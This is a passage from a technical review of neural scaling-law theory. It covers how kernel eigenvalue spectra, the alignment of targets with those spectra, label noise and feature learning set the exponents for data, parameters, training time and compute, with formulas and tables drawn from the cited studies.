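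If N is fixed and D keeps growing, the loss plateaus at about L₀ · N^(−α_K). Maloney and colleagues explain this by how much of the spectrum's power law the student can access. The features in the training sample can vary in at most min(N, D) directions, so the usable power law stops there. Once D exceeds N, more data can't extend it.

The loss scales differently once the power law in the data ends. If N is larger than M, the loss falls sharply towards zero as D approaches M, because M noiseless examples are enough to determine M unknown weights. With noise in the training answers, the loss eventually falls as 1/D. If the scaling exponent was below 1, the loss would therefore fall faster after the spectrum ends. Language models have shown no such break, and Maloney and colleagues take this as a sign that M for text is larger than any N or D tried so far. That inference holds only if language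 models resemble the linear model closely enough to have an M.

M is not the intrinsic dimension, d. Maloney and colleagues estimated d by simulating data from their model and measuring the distance between nearest neighbours, which falls as D^(−1/d) on a d-dimensional manifold. In the simulations, this distance fell roughly as D^(−α_K/12), whatever the value of M, so data with α_K = 1 and 3,000 components appeared to have a dimension of about 12.

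The loss exponent in this model is therefore about 12/d, three times the 4/d estimate. The data also vary in all 3,000 directions, so the apparent dimension reflects how quickly the variances fall. Schulte and Rügamer suspected that dimension estimates in real networks do too.

### Where the power law comes from

Not all data have a power-law spectrum. Maloney and colleagues find no scaling law in the loss when inputs vary equally in every direction. They also measured the spectra of two natural datasets, CIFAR-10 images and Wikipedia text. In both, the eigenvalues followed a power law from about the tenth onwards, over a few orders of magnitude. An approximate power law is enough to produce the scaling in the loss.

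The text spectrum is harder to interpret than the image spectrum. The researchers turned tokens into numbers using GPT-2's embedding table, which training had already shaped. They also measured individual tokens, whereas a language model predicts from whole contexts.

A linear model of raw inputs can't support a long scaling law, because it has at most as many directions to learn as each input has values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that limit is 3,072. Multiplying the pixels by a larger random matrix adds features but no new directions. When Maloney and colleagues also applied a ReLU to each result, the power law extended well beyond 3,072, with a slightly shallower slope. They could not derive this extension for realistic data, and left open how a nonlinear layer changes the spectrum.

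Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) gave part of the answer in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*. Most theories of kernel learning assume a power law in the kernel's eigenvalues, but they assumed one in the data and derived the eigenvalues from it. Their kernels are polynomials in the inner product of two inputs, and their data are Gaussian, with the jth variance proportional to j^(−s). In the notation used above, s = 1 + α_K. They proved that for s above 1, the kernel's eigenvalues fall with the same power s, apart from logarithmic factors.

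The quadratic kernel shows why. Its features are products of two input components, and their eigenvalues are, up to constants, products of two variances. The pair of components j and k therefore has an eigenvalue of about (jk)^(−s). The number of pairs with a product of at most X grows as X log X, so an eigenvalue of size X^(−s) has a rank of about X log X. Solving for the eigenvalue at rank i gives roughly

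(log i / i)^s

The power is still s, with a logarithm that slows the decline.

When data vary equally in all directions, the kernel eigenvalues fall in steps. With 1,000 input dimensions, on the order of a thousand eigenvalues lie near 10^(−3), on the order of a million near 10^(−6), and so on. The eigenvalues of power-law data decline gradually because the variance differs between directions.

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, extended this to a random layer of finite width. The layer multiplies Gaussian data by a random matrix and applies a polynomial of degree p to each result. For s above 1, they proved upper and lower bounds that both have the form

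(log^(p−1)(i + 1) / i)^s

With p = 1 there is no logarithm, and with p = 2 the formula is essentially the one above. The theorem also explains the longer power law for polynomials. A layer of degree p can have almost as many units as the number of inputs raised to the power p. With 1,000 inputs and p = 2, that is almost a million.

The exact statement is about very wide layers. The tight bounds apply up to a rank proportional to the width divided by the (p + 1)-th power of the width's logarithm. At a width of 10,000 and p = 2, that rank is about 13 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. At higher ranks, the bounds allow larger logarithmic factors.

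These factors have a large effect on the loss exponent, because α_K is the slope of the eigenvalues minus 1. Paquette and colleagues tested data with a slope of 1.31, for which α_K is 0.31. After one quadratic or cubic layer, the slope fitted between ranks 11 and 200 was 1.06 to 1.17, so α_K fell to 0.06 to 0.17. Halving the loss takes about 9 times as much data when α_K is 0.31, about 60 times as much when it is 0.17 and about 100,000 times as much when it is 0.06.

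The correction also shrinks slowly. If the quadratic formula still holds at rank one million, the local slope there is only 1.22. Predicting a measured loss curve from the asymptotic exponent could therefore give badly wrong results, even though the theorem is correct.

The theorem does not cover ReLU or non-Gaussian data, but the experiments suggest it extends to both to some degree. Random ReLU and tanh layers made the fitted slope shallower by at most 0.26. Replacing real CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian data of the same covariance changed the ReLU spectrum by only a few percent.

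Paquette and colleagues also tracked the spectrum of CIFAR-10 through the layers of several networks. At every layer, the spectrum was close to a power law between ranks 11 and 200, but the slope varied. In random fully connected networks, it became shallower with each layer. The table gives some of the other slopes and the α_K that each implies.

| Representation of CIFAR-10 | Slope | Implied α_K |
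|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Random ResNet-20, across its layers | 1.13 to 1.34 | 0.13 to 0.34 |
| Trained ResNet-20, last layer | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Trained convolutional network, last layer | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| Trained fully connected network, last layer | 1.53 | 0.53 |

So random layers preserve the power-law form better than they preserve the exponent. In the trained networks, the last layer's spectrum is steeper than that of the raw images, so training also changes the spectrum, by an amount that a theory with frozen features cannot predict.

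The choice of fitting range adds some uncertainty. Between ranks 1 and 100, the slope for the raw images is 1.29 instead of 1.35, which lowers α_K from 0.35 to 0.29. An error of 0.06 in the slope would be more than half of a predicted exponent as small as the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues found for data.

### Does the spectrum explain the exponent?

Two accounts explain why a kernel's eigenvalues follow a power law. In the first, the data have few dimensions and the kernel has limited smoothness, which gives α_K = t/d if the bound is saturated. In the second, the data vary by unequal amounts in very many directions, and the exponent comes from the data. The second account doesn't require a rough kernel. The polynomial kernels that Wortsman and Loureiro study are perfectly smooth, and on data with a small, fixed number of components they have only finitely many nonzero eigenvalues.

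Switching to a smoother kernel on the same images should raise α_K under the first account but leave it about the same, apart from logarithms, under the second. A shallower slope after a random layer doesn't settle which account is right, since the logarithms alone can produce one.

For a linear model with a random target, the spectrum explains the loss exponent. Researchers can measure α_K from the inputs, without labels or a loss curve. The MNIST experiment supports the prediction. The derivation also explains why the exponents for parameters and data are the same, and when they should differ.

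The kernel argument doesn't explain the value of α_K. An exponent of 0.35 in the loss becomes an exponent of 1.35 in the eigenvalues of the features, and the inheritance results trace that back to the variances of the raw data. This leaves open why the variances in photographs fall at that rate. For images, this is progress, because the remaining question is about the data and anyone can answer it by measurement. For text, it is less clear that the remaining question is about the data, because the spectrum that Maloney and colleagues measured depends on an embedding that a language model had to learn first.

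## How the target function changes the spectral exponent

The loss exponent equals α_K only because Bahri et al. assume a random teacher. Real labels may relate to the kernel differently. For example, whether a handwritten digit is odd or even could depend mostly on a few kernel eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, or on thousands with small ones. Two tasks with the same kernel spectrum can therefore have different loss exponents.

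### Two rates of decay

Let the kernel's eigenvalues fall as λ_i = i^(−a), where a = 1 + α_K. Any target is a sum of components, one along each of the kernel's eigenfunctions. The target's power along eigenfunction i is the average squared size of that component, which we assume falls as i^(−b). The total power is finite only if b > 1. Target alignment is the share of the power along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, so it increases with b.

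Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the loss for any spectrum and any target. They used two approximate methods, the replica method and a calculation of how one extra example changes the average error, and both gave the same formula. Without noise or regularisation, and for power laws at large D, it becomes

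L(D) ∝ Σ i^(−b) · (1 − p_i)²

As before, p_i = λ_i/(λ_i + τ) is the share of direction i that the model has learned, and τ falls as D^(−a). The earlier formula for a random teacher used 1 − p_i where this one uses (1 − p_i)², but the two agree for that teacher once we restore the constant factor we left out here.

The student has learned almost nothing about directions ranked far beyond D. They contribute their full power:

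Σ_{i>D} i^(−b) ≈ D^(−(b−1))/(b − 1)

The student has learned the strong directions almost completely, but a small error remains in each. For these directions 1 − p_i is about τ/λ_i, which is proportional to (i/D)^a, so together they contribute about

D^(−2a) · Σ_{i<D} i^(2a−b)

If b is below 2a + 1, this sum grows as D^(2a−b+1), and the contribution is again proportional to D^(−(b−1)). If b is above 2a + 1, the sum approaches a constant and the contribution falls as D^(−2a). The slower rate dominates at large D, so

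α_D = min(b − 1, 2a)

The limit of 2a arises because many functions fit D examples exactly, and kernel regression selects the one with the smallest weights. That function fits a small part of the target's strong components using faint directions, so it slightly underestimates the strong components. When nearly all of the target lies in strong directions, this underestimate accounts for most of the remaining error.

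The table shows three targets for a kernel with a = 1.5.

| b | Target power beyond the first 100 directions | b − 1 | 2a | Exponent α_D | Growth in data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 36% | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 5 | Almost none | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.3 times |

In the first two rows, the exponent doesn't depend on a. The kernel still matters because it determines the directions and their order, but how steeply its eigenvalues fall affects the exponent only when the target is so well aligned that 2a is the smaller number.

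Bahri and colleagues solved the case in the middle row. Their random teacher's power in direction i is proportional to λ_i, so b = a and the formula gives α_K. With the same kernel, b would be 1.2 only if the teacher's squared weights grew with rank i as i^0.3.

### The same formula from smoothness

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, had already found the two limits in a setting where dimension appears explicitly. Their inputs form a regular grid in d dimensions, and their kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs, so its directions are waves. At frequency f, the student kernel's strength falls as f^(−α_S) and the target's power as f^(−α_T). For this case they proved that

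α_D = min(α_T − d, 2α_S)/d

A wave of frequency f has a rank of about f^d, so a = α_S/d and b = α_T/d. Substituting these gives the formula above. In simulations with random points on a sphere, the exponents approached the same values as D grew.

When the target function limits the exponent, the exponent equals 2s/d, where s = (α_T − d)/2 is roughly the number of derivatives the target has. The 4/d law corresponds to s = 2, which cannot be confirmed by measuring the inputs' dimension. Spigler and colleagues used the distances between neighbouring images to estimate dimensions of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. They also measured kernel regression exponents of about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which imply s of about 3 and 1.75 at those dimensions.

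### Source and capacity conditions

Statisticians described kernels and targets in this way well before neural scaling laws attracted attention. The standard reference, Caponnetto and De Vito's 2007 paper *Optimal rates for the regularized least-squares algorithm*, makes two assumptions. The capacity condition requires the eigenvalues to fall at some minimum rate, and the source condition requires the target's power, measured relative to the eigenvalues, to do so too.

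Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, translate between the many notations in this literature. In their version, a describes the capacity and a number r describes the source, with

b = 1 + 2ar

The noise-free exponent is then 2a · min(r, 1). If r is above 1/2, the kernel's features can represent the target with weights whose squares have a finite sum. Below 1/2, the sum is infinite, so guarantees that require it to be finite don't apply. Bahri and colleagues' random teacher always has r below 1/2, with r = 1/6 when a = 1.5.

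The original conditions are inequalities, so they give bounds on the loss. Cui and colleagues assume exact power laws, which lets them calculate the exponent itself.

The conditions also apply to models with a limited number of random features. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan extended the analysis to linear random-feature models, and Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) derived rates for random features under the same conditions.

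A simple case shows that the target can break the duality between parameters and data. With unlimited data and N random mixtures of the kernel's features, the student finds the best fit that its features allow, and the loss contains 1 − p_i without the square. The strong directions then contribute N^(−a) instead of N^(−2a), so

α_N = min(b − 1, a)

The parameter and data exponents are equal as long as b is at most a + 1, as it is for the random teacher. For b = 5 and a = 1.5, however, the parameter exponent is 1.5 and the data exponent is 3.

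### Noise in the labels

Spigler and Bordelon found larger exponents than the classical ones. Cui and colleagues showed that the difference came from noise. The classical results assume noisy training answers and well-chosen regularisation, whereas the newer ones assumed noiseless answers. Spigler and colleagues had attributed the difference to studying typical cases instead of the worst case.

The noise-free exponent is α₀ = min(b − 1, 2a). Suppose each training answer also contains independent noise of variance σ². Without regularisation, fitting this noise adds the roughly constant term that Maloney and colleagues calculated, here about (a − 1)σ². This does little harm while data are scarce, because the student fits the noise mostly in directions where the data vary little, which hardly affect its predictions. The reducible loss first falls as D^(−α₀), then reaches a plateau that more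 data does not lower.

Regularisation, here a penalty on large weights, removes this plateau but slows learning. Suppose the penalty is strong enough that the student learns only about m directions. It then misses the target's power beyond rank m, which is about m^(−(b−1)). Noise in the m weights that it does learn adds about σ²m/D. A larger m reduces the first error but increases the second, and the best choice makes them about equal. This gives m ∝ (D/σ²)^(1/b), and the reducible loss falls as

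(σ²/D)^((b−1)/b)

The same reasoning works when 2a is the limit. In both cases, noise changes the exponent from

α₀ to α₀/(1 + α₀)

The second value is the classical rate, and it is always below 1.

The change begins when the noise-free loss has fallen to about σ², which happens at

D ≈ σ^(−2/α₀)

For the kernel with a = 1.5 and noise of σ = 0.1, the exponent at b = 1.5 drops from 0.5 to 0.33 at around 10,000 examples. At b = 1.2, it drops only from 0.2 to 0.17, and not until about 10 billion examples. At b = 5, noise matters after about five examples, and beyond about 100 the exponent settles at 0.75 instead of 3. Someone who fitted a learning curve before the exponent dropped would overestimate the benefit of further data and could not detect the error from the fit.

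Cui and colleagues' derivation isn't fully rigorous, because it takes the number of features to infinity before letting D grow, a case the underlying theorem doesn't cover. Still, their simulations agree closely with the predicted slopes. They also saw the crossover on real images after adding noise to the labels. On Fashion-MNIST without regularisation, a single curve first followed the predicted slope and then flattened.

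A badly chosen penalty can reduce the exponent even when there is no noise. Bordelon and colleagues found that if the penalty stays fixed as the dataset grows, the exponent is α₀/a instead of α₀, because the number of learned directions grows only as D^(1/a).

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) showed in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* that any part of the target that the kernel can't express acts like noise, even when the labels are clean.

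Language-model training targets are very noisy, since each context usually appears with only one continuation. If the kernel theory applied to language models at all, the slower rate would probably be the relevant one. The data exponent of 0.37 from the Chinchilla refit would then correspond to a noise-free exponent of about 0.59. This is only an illustration, since the theory assumes squared error and a fixed kernel.

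### Evidence from real labels

Canatar and colleagues showed directly that the spectrum alone does not determine how fast the error falls. They used the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network for two tasks on MNIST, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for both sets of images, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s.

The difference was in the target. Canatar and colleagues measured the share of the target's power in the first i directions, for every i, and found that it rose faster for 0s and 1s. When they compared MNIST with CIFAR-10 under a Gaussian kernel, the eigenvalues were again similar but the alignment was very different. In both comparisons, the full formula predicted the learning curves closely.

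Bahri and colleagues report a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 images in their supplement. They used four sets of fixed features, three from infinitely wide networks and one from a trained Wide ResNet. For each set, they compared the real labels with labels from a random linear teacher. The loss fell more slowly for the real labels in every case, so α_K would have predicted too fast a fall.

They also measured the target's weights. For the random teacher, the weights were roughly constant across ranks, as the theory assumes. For the real labels, they were roughly constant only with the two best-performing sets of features, and even then the exponent was smaller than for the random teacher. Roughly constant weights may not be constant enough, because a squared weight that grows with rank i as i^0.1 lowers the exponent by 0.1. Such a weight only doubles between rank 1 and rank 1,000, which is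 easy to miss on a logarithmic plot.

Cui and colleagues measured a and r on real datasets without using the learning curves. From their values we can predict the scaling exponent, first from the spectrum alone and then from the spectrum and target together.

| Data and kernel | a | b | Spectrum alone (a − 1) | With the target (b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, polynomial | 1.3 | 1.34 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
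| MNIST, polynomial | 1.2 | 1.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 1.65 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Superconductors, Gaussian | 2.7 | 1.25 | 1.70 | 0.25 |

The last dataset contains 81 attributes of about 21,000 materials, and the target is the temperature at which each becomes superconducting. The exponent calculated from the spectrum alone is nearly seven times the one that also accounts for the target. On MNIST, the spectrum alone gives the Gaussian kernel an exponent more than three times the polynomial kernel's, but the two exponents are nearly the same once the target is included.

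Cui and colleagues report very good agreement between the learning curves and the predictions that include the target. For the superconductor data, the noise-free and noisy exponents are too close to tell which applies. The four values of r lie between 0.046 and 0.15, far below 1/2, so guarantees that require finite weights would not apply to any of these tasks.

Spigler and colleagues made a similar prediction for noise-free labels. They measured the target's power along the kernel's directions and predicted exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10. The learning curves gave about 0.4 and 0.1, for both Gaussian and Laplace kernels. They describe this as good agreement, and it is good enough to explain why the two datasets differ, but the CIFAR-10 prediction is much weaker as a forecast of how much data is needed. Halving the loss takes about 20,000 times as much data with the predicted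 exponent of 0.07, but only about 1,000 times as much with the measured 0.1.

*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) tested kernels taken from large image networks, including ResNets pretrained on ImageNet. These kernels perform well enough to be relevant to practice. On CIFAR-100, regression with the kernel of a pretrained ResNet-34 misclassified 19.0% of test images, compared with 15.9% after fine-tuning the whole network.

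Wei and colleagues found that the kernels of pretrained networks generalised better than those of random networks, even though their eigenvalues fell more slowly. The slower decay alone should have made learning slower, but they found that better alignment with the labels more than made up for it. Paquette and colleagues found that training made the spectrum steeper, but they measured the last layer's activations, not the whole network's tangent kernel.

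### What to measure before making a prediction

A prediction needs the kernel, its eigenvalues on the data, the target's power in each direction, the noise level and the amount of regularisation. Unlike the eigenvalues, the target's power requires labels. For a fixed kernel, the procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of examples in a sample, and find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the resulting table.
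2. Project the labels onto each eigenvector to get the target's power in that direction.
3. Fit a and b to the two sequences, or put the measured values directly into the formula for the loss.

None of these steps involves training the model or looking at its learning curve, but they don't necessarily take less compute than training. Finding all the eigenvectors for a sample takes as much compute as kernel regression on the same sample, up to a constant factor. The procedure saves compute only if a small sample is enough to predict the loss on a much larger one.

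Most of the successful tests didn't try this. Bordelon and colleagues, for instance, found the eigenvectors and target weights from 8,000 labelled MNIST digits, then predicted the error of models trained on subsets of those same digits. The predictions matched the errors of both kernel regression and a trained neural network. This confirms the formula, but the measurements had used all the test images and their labels. A genuine forecast would have to assume that the power laws continue beyond the ranks measured. Cui and colleagues chose the range for their fits by eye because the power laws held over only part of each sequence.

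Wei and colleagues found that eigenvalues measured on a sample approach their true values slowly, so the slope in a small sample can differ from the slope in the full distribution. They developed ways to estimate the eigenvalue decay and the alignment from limited data, and report that these two quantities are enough to predict the rate for kernel regression on natural images.

They also tested an older shortcut that avoids the target's power altogether. Generalised cross-validation, which dates from the 1970s, estimates the test loss by multiplying the training loss by

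(the average of λ/(λ + λ̂_i))^(−2)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and λ̂_i are the eigenvalues measured on the training sample. If a strongly fitted model leaves little training error, the factor is large and corrects for the overfitting. The estimate was accurate for both random and pretrained networks over a wide range of dataset sizes. But it gives the loss at the current D, so predicting the loss at a larger D still requires an exponent.

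In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) proved a formula for the loss in a Gaussian model and found that it also reproduces the learning curves of several real datasets. Some of their examples use features already learned by a neural network.

The 2025 paper *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* aims to work from simple statistics of the inputs and labels, without computing the kernel matrix of pairwise similarities. Wortsman and Loureiro's result on polynomial kernels does part of this by deriving the kernel's eigenvalues from the variances of the data. The target's power along each eigenfunction still has to be estimated from the labels.

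For a network that learns its own features, the main obstacle to deriving the exponent is finding the right kernel. Measurements on the untrained network can give the wrong exponent, and the kernel that matches the trained network's features is available only after training.

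## Networks that learn features, and scaling with training time and compute

A kernel describes a neural network exactly only if training leaves the network's internal features almost unchanged. Very wide networks can meet this condition. Suppose the output is a randomly weighted sum over the w units of the last hidden layer, divided by √w. If training moves every unit in the direction that helps, the changes add up, so each unit has to change by only about 1/√w to move the output by a given amount, or about a thousandth when w is a million. As w grows, these changes shrink toward zero, the neural tangent kernel keeps its initial value, and training becomes kernel regression.

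Practical networks fall outside this limit for two reasons. First, the equivalence holds only when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, and practical networks nearly always have far more examples than units. Second, the limit depends on dividing by √w, which is a choice. Dividing by w instead makes each unit change by the same amount at every width, so even an infinitely wide network learns features. Maximal update parameterisation has the same aim.

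The architecture fixes the initial kernel before any data arrive. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a network can therefore improve by changing its features if that kernel is poorly aligned with the target. For scaling laws, it matters whether this reduces the error by a constant factor or increases the exponent.

### Networks compared with their own kernels

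Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured data exponents for convolutional networks and their kernels on two tasks. One was telling dogs from horses in small synthetic photographs, and the other was telling whether the digit in a photograph of a house number was odd or even. All the models used the same optimiser settings, and the networks were set up in a way that guaranteed they would match their kernels at infinite width.

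| Model | Exponent, dogs and horses | Exponent, odd and even digits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 0.28 |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 0.22 |
| Kernel of the actual network before training | 0.185 | 0.19 |

On the first task, the network needs about 10 times as many images to halve its error, and the infinite-width kernel needs 26 times as many. These exponents describe the share of misclassified images, not the loss, and come from training sets of 500 to 64,000 images.

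The advantage persisted in networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide, which both had exponents of about 0.28. The learning rate mattered more. Tripling it raised the exponent to 0.333, and dividing it by 1,000 lowered it to 0.204, between the two kernels' values. High learning rates therefore seem to account for much of the gain, although on a synthetic task the network still outperformed its kernels at very low learning rates.

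Vyas and colleagues also widened the networks while keeping the training set fixed. Performance improved at first, then deteriorated towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Sufficiently wide networks therefore do approach the kernel limit, but on these tasks they perform worse there than at moderate width.

No single kernel gives the network's exponent, even if it is taken from a trained network, because that exponent comes from a kernel that keeps improving as the dataset grows. A kernel extracted after training on a set of images performed much like the network when refitted to the same images. But a kernel frozen after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images had an exponent of only about 0.10, lower than the untrained kernel's, although its learned features reduced the error on small samples.

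The kernel also kept changing during training. Its error fell at a steady rate on logarithmic axes from about half a pass through the data until the network had nearly fitted its training set.

### Adding training time to the linear model

Bordelon et al. worked out how training time affects scaling when the kernel is fixed, which gives a baseline for seeing what a moving kernel might change. Their dynamical model is a random-feature model trained by gradient descent. As before, the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−a) and the target's power in that direction is i^(−b).

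Gradient descent learns direction i after a time of about 1/λ_i, or i^a. After t steps it has therefore learned about t^(1/a) directions, and the remaining power is

L(t) ∝ t^(−q), with q = (b − 1)/a

With enough training, the exponent for model size or dataset size is b − 1 instead, except on very easy tasks. If a and b are both 1.5, the exponent is 0.5 for parameters and data but 0.33 for training time. With these values, the hundredth direction takes about 1,000 steps to learn, and the ten-thousandth takes about a million.

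In single-pass training, D also sets the number of steps, so dataset size is not a separate limit. The measured data exponent α_D should therefore be q, not b − 1. A kernel theory that assumes training to completion would overestimate α_D.

Compute, C, is proportional to N times t. The best use of it makes the shortage of time and the shortage of parameters contribute about equally, so t should grow as N^a. That gives

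N ∝ C^(1/(1+a)) and L ∝ C^(−(b−1)/(1+a))

For a = b = 1.5, the compute exponent is 0.2, and halving the loss takes 32 times as much compute.

Bordelon et al. tested this by training networks to distinguish living things from objects in CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The initial kernel gave a = 2.0 and b − 1 = 0.15, which predicts a compute exponent of 0.05. Linearised networks, whose features can't change, matched that value, while ordinary networks of the same design had a clearly larger exponent.

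The model also implies that making one network larger uses compute better than averaging several small ones, since averaging removes only the variation between random starts. Kim and colleagues' results don't fit this prediction well, because their ensembles of language models beat the estimated limit for a single model on a fixed dataset.

Reusing data complicates the power law in time. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, derived equations for plain gradient descent, weight decay and training with added random noise. Each direction is learned at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue and to D, but the finite sample also couples the directions, which slows learning. With added noise, random errors build up as the mean prediction improves, so the test error falls and then rises. Fitting an exponent in time therefore makes sense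 only before the minimum, and stopping there gives the lowest test error.

### Phases of compute-optimal training

Bordelon et al. considered only the shortages of time and parameters. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, found two further terms when each training step uses a small batch of new examples. For a above 1, and leaving out coefficients, the loss is about

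t^(−q) + N^(−min(b−1, a)) + t^(−(1−1/a))/N + t^(−(2−1/a))

The first two terms come from directions the model has not yet learned and directions it can't represent. The third arises because random features spread part of each strong direction across many weak ones, which take longer to learn. This term matters only if b is greater than a + 1. The fourth is noise from the small batches.

The values of a and b determine which two terms are equal at the best model size, and this produces the phases. The table gives five of the seven phases in the notation used here. The other two require eigenvalues that fall even more slowly than in phase IVa.

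| Phase | Eigenvalues | Target | Best N grows as | Compute exponent of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | a > 1 | b < a + 1 | C^(1/(a+1)) | (b − 1)/(a + 1) |
| II | a > 1 | a + 1 < b < 2a | C^((b−a)/b) | (b − 1)/b |
| III | a > 1 | b > 2a | C^(1/2) | 1 − 1/(2a) |
| Ib | a < 1 | 1 < b < a + 1 | C^(1/2) | (b − 1)/2 |
| IVa | 0.59 < a < 1 | b > a + 1 | C^(1/2) | a/2 |

Simulations agreed well with the formulas for phases Ia, II and III. On the boundary between phases II and III, the measured compute exponent was 0.648 and the predicted one 0.643. In phase IV, close agreement would need larger models than the researchers could simulate. Paquette and colleagues also warn that the measured exponents were still drifting at the largest sizes they could reach in a day on one graphics processor, especially near some phase boundaries. A power law fitted to small models may therefore be steeper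 or shallower than the final one, even when the theory is exact.

In three of the phases, the best model size grows as the square root of compute, whatever the exact values of a and b. Paquette and colleagues connect this with the Chinchilla result that parameters and data should grow equally. The equal split is not enough to identify a phase, though, because the loss has an exponent too. The Chinchilla refit implies a compute exponent of

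α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D) ≈ 0.18

Phase III always gives an exponent above 0.5, and phase IVa gives at least 0.29, so neither resembles language-model training. Phase Ib can give 0.18, with b at about 1.36, but its eigenvalues fall so slowly that their sum grows without limit unless the data have a finite number of directions. The theory has to let the number of directions grow with the model. Phase Ia, the phase in which the loss reduces to one term in parameters plus one in training time, as in the Chinchilla formula, can also come close to 0.18 if a is only slightly above 1.

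### A proof of the additive formula, and a test

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved a result of this type for finite N and D. Their model is linear, its inputs are Gaussian, the training answers are noisy, and it sees each example once with a decreasing learning rate. For a random teacher, which has b = a, the loss is within constant factors of

σ² + N^(−(a−1)) + D^(−(a−1)/a)

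where σ² is the noise variance and D carries a logarithmic correction. Unlike the replica calculation, this comes with matching upper and lower bounds. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula to simulations with a = 1.5, the exponents were 0.54 and 0.34, close to the predicted 0.50 and 0.33.

The proof also offers an explanation for why the Chinchilla formula has no term that grows with N, even though standard statistical theory says that a larger model should fit more of the noise in its training data. In a single pass, the model learns only about D^(1/a) directions, so it fits noise only in those, however many parameters it has. Lin and colleagues describe the resulting error as strictly smaller than the other terms, but in their formula it scales with the same power of D as the last term when the model is large. It can therefore raise the coefficient but does not change the exponent. They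 suggest that repeated passes weaken this limit on fitting noise, which would explain why the simple formula fits less well when language models reuse data.

Lin and colleagues extend the theorem to other targets with b below a + 1. The parameter exponent is then b − 1. The data exponent is (b − 1)/a if b is at most a, and (b − 1)/b if b is larger and the learning rate is well chosen. Since the divisor is never smaller than b,

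α_D ≤ α_N/(1 + α_N)

Havrilla and Liao's formulas imply the data exponent on the right-hand side. The Chinchilla refit gives a larger exponent, as do Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer language models under both parameterisations. Either the additive formula has distorted the measured exponents, or this kind of linear model learns too slowly from data to describe language models.

### When feature learning changes the exponent

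*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the dynamical model so that gradient descent trains the features as well as the weights. The output is still a weighted sum of N features. A constant γ sets how fast the features change, and γ = 0 gives the original model, where the features are fixed.

If q is above 1, the initial kernel can represent the target with weights whose squares have a finite sum. Feature learning then speeds up training by a constant factor, and the exponent stays at q. If q is below 1, that sum is infinite. The weights keep growing as the model learns more directions, and the kernel grows with them.

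Call the new time exponent χ. The theory shows that the kernel grows as t^(1−χ), so t steps of training do the work of about t^(2−χ) steps with the initial kernel. Since the loss of a frozen model falls as the number of steps to the power −q,

χ = q(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2q/(1 + q)

| q | Time exponent, frozen features | Time exponent, learned features | Growth in steps needed to halve the loss |
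|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 45 times instead of about 1,000 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 4 times instead of 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2.2 times instead of 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.6 times in both cases |

The gain is greatest on the hardest tasks, where the exponent nearly doubles, and it also appears sooner on those tasks. The slope changes at about t = γ^(−1/(1−χ)), ignoring constants. With γ = 0.1, that is 100 steps for q = 0.33 but a billion steps for q = 0.8, so an experiment with q = 0.8 might show only the old exponent.

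The compute exponent improves less than the time exponent. For a = b = 1.5, it rises from 0.20 to 0.25, so halving the loss takes 16 times as much compute instead of 32. The best model size for a given compute C also grows faster, as C^0.5 instead of C^0.4. Model size and training time then grow at the same rate, as in the Chinchilla result, but only because of the values of a and b chosen here.

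Real tasks usually seem to be hard in this sense. Cui and colleagues measured q between about 0.09 and 0.3 on four real datasets, and for these values the formula would multiply the time exponent by 1.5 to 1.8.

The model's formulas give a parameter exponent of b − 1 with or without feature learning, but this largely follows from an assumption. Bordelon and colleagues restrict the learned features to combinations of the N initial ones. They explain that without this restriction, a model with a single feature could fit the whole target, and there would be no parameter scaling law. A real network can learn features that are not combinations of its initial ones.

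The researchers tested the time exponent on ordinary nonlinear networks. In one set of experiments, four-layer networks learned functions of an angle, built from waves of increasing frequency. Here b depends on how fast the waves' strength falls with frequency, and a depends on the activation function. The formula predicted the slope well in every case, including those with q above 1, where it predicts no change. This is good evidence because both a and b were known before training.

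They also trained convolutional networks on about a million generated images of handwritten digits, and the formula again worked well. On CIFAR-5M, the loss first followed the predicted slope and then fell faster than predicted. Reweighting the initial features may therefore explain the early gain, but explaining the later gain requires something the model leaves out.

### Learning which directions matter

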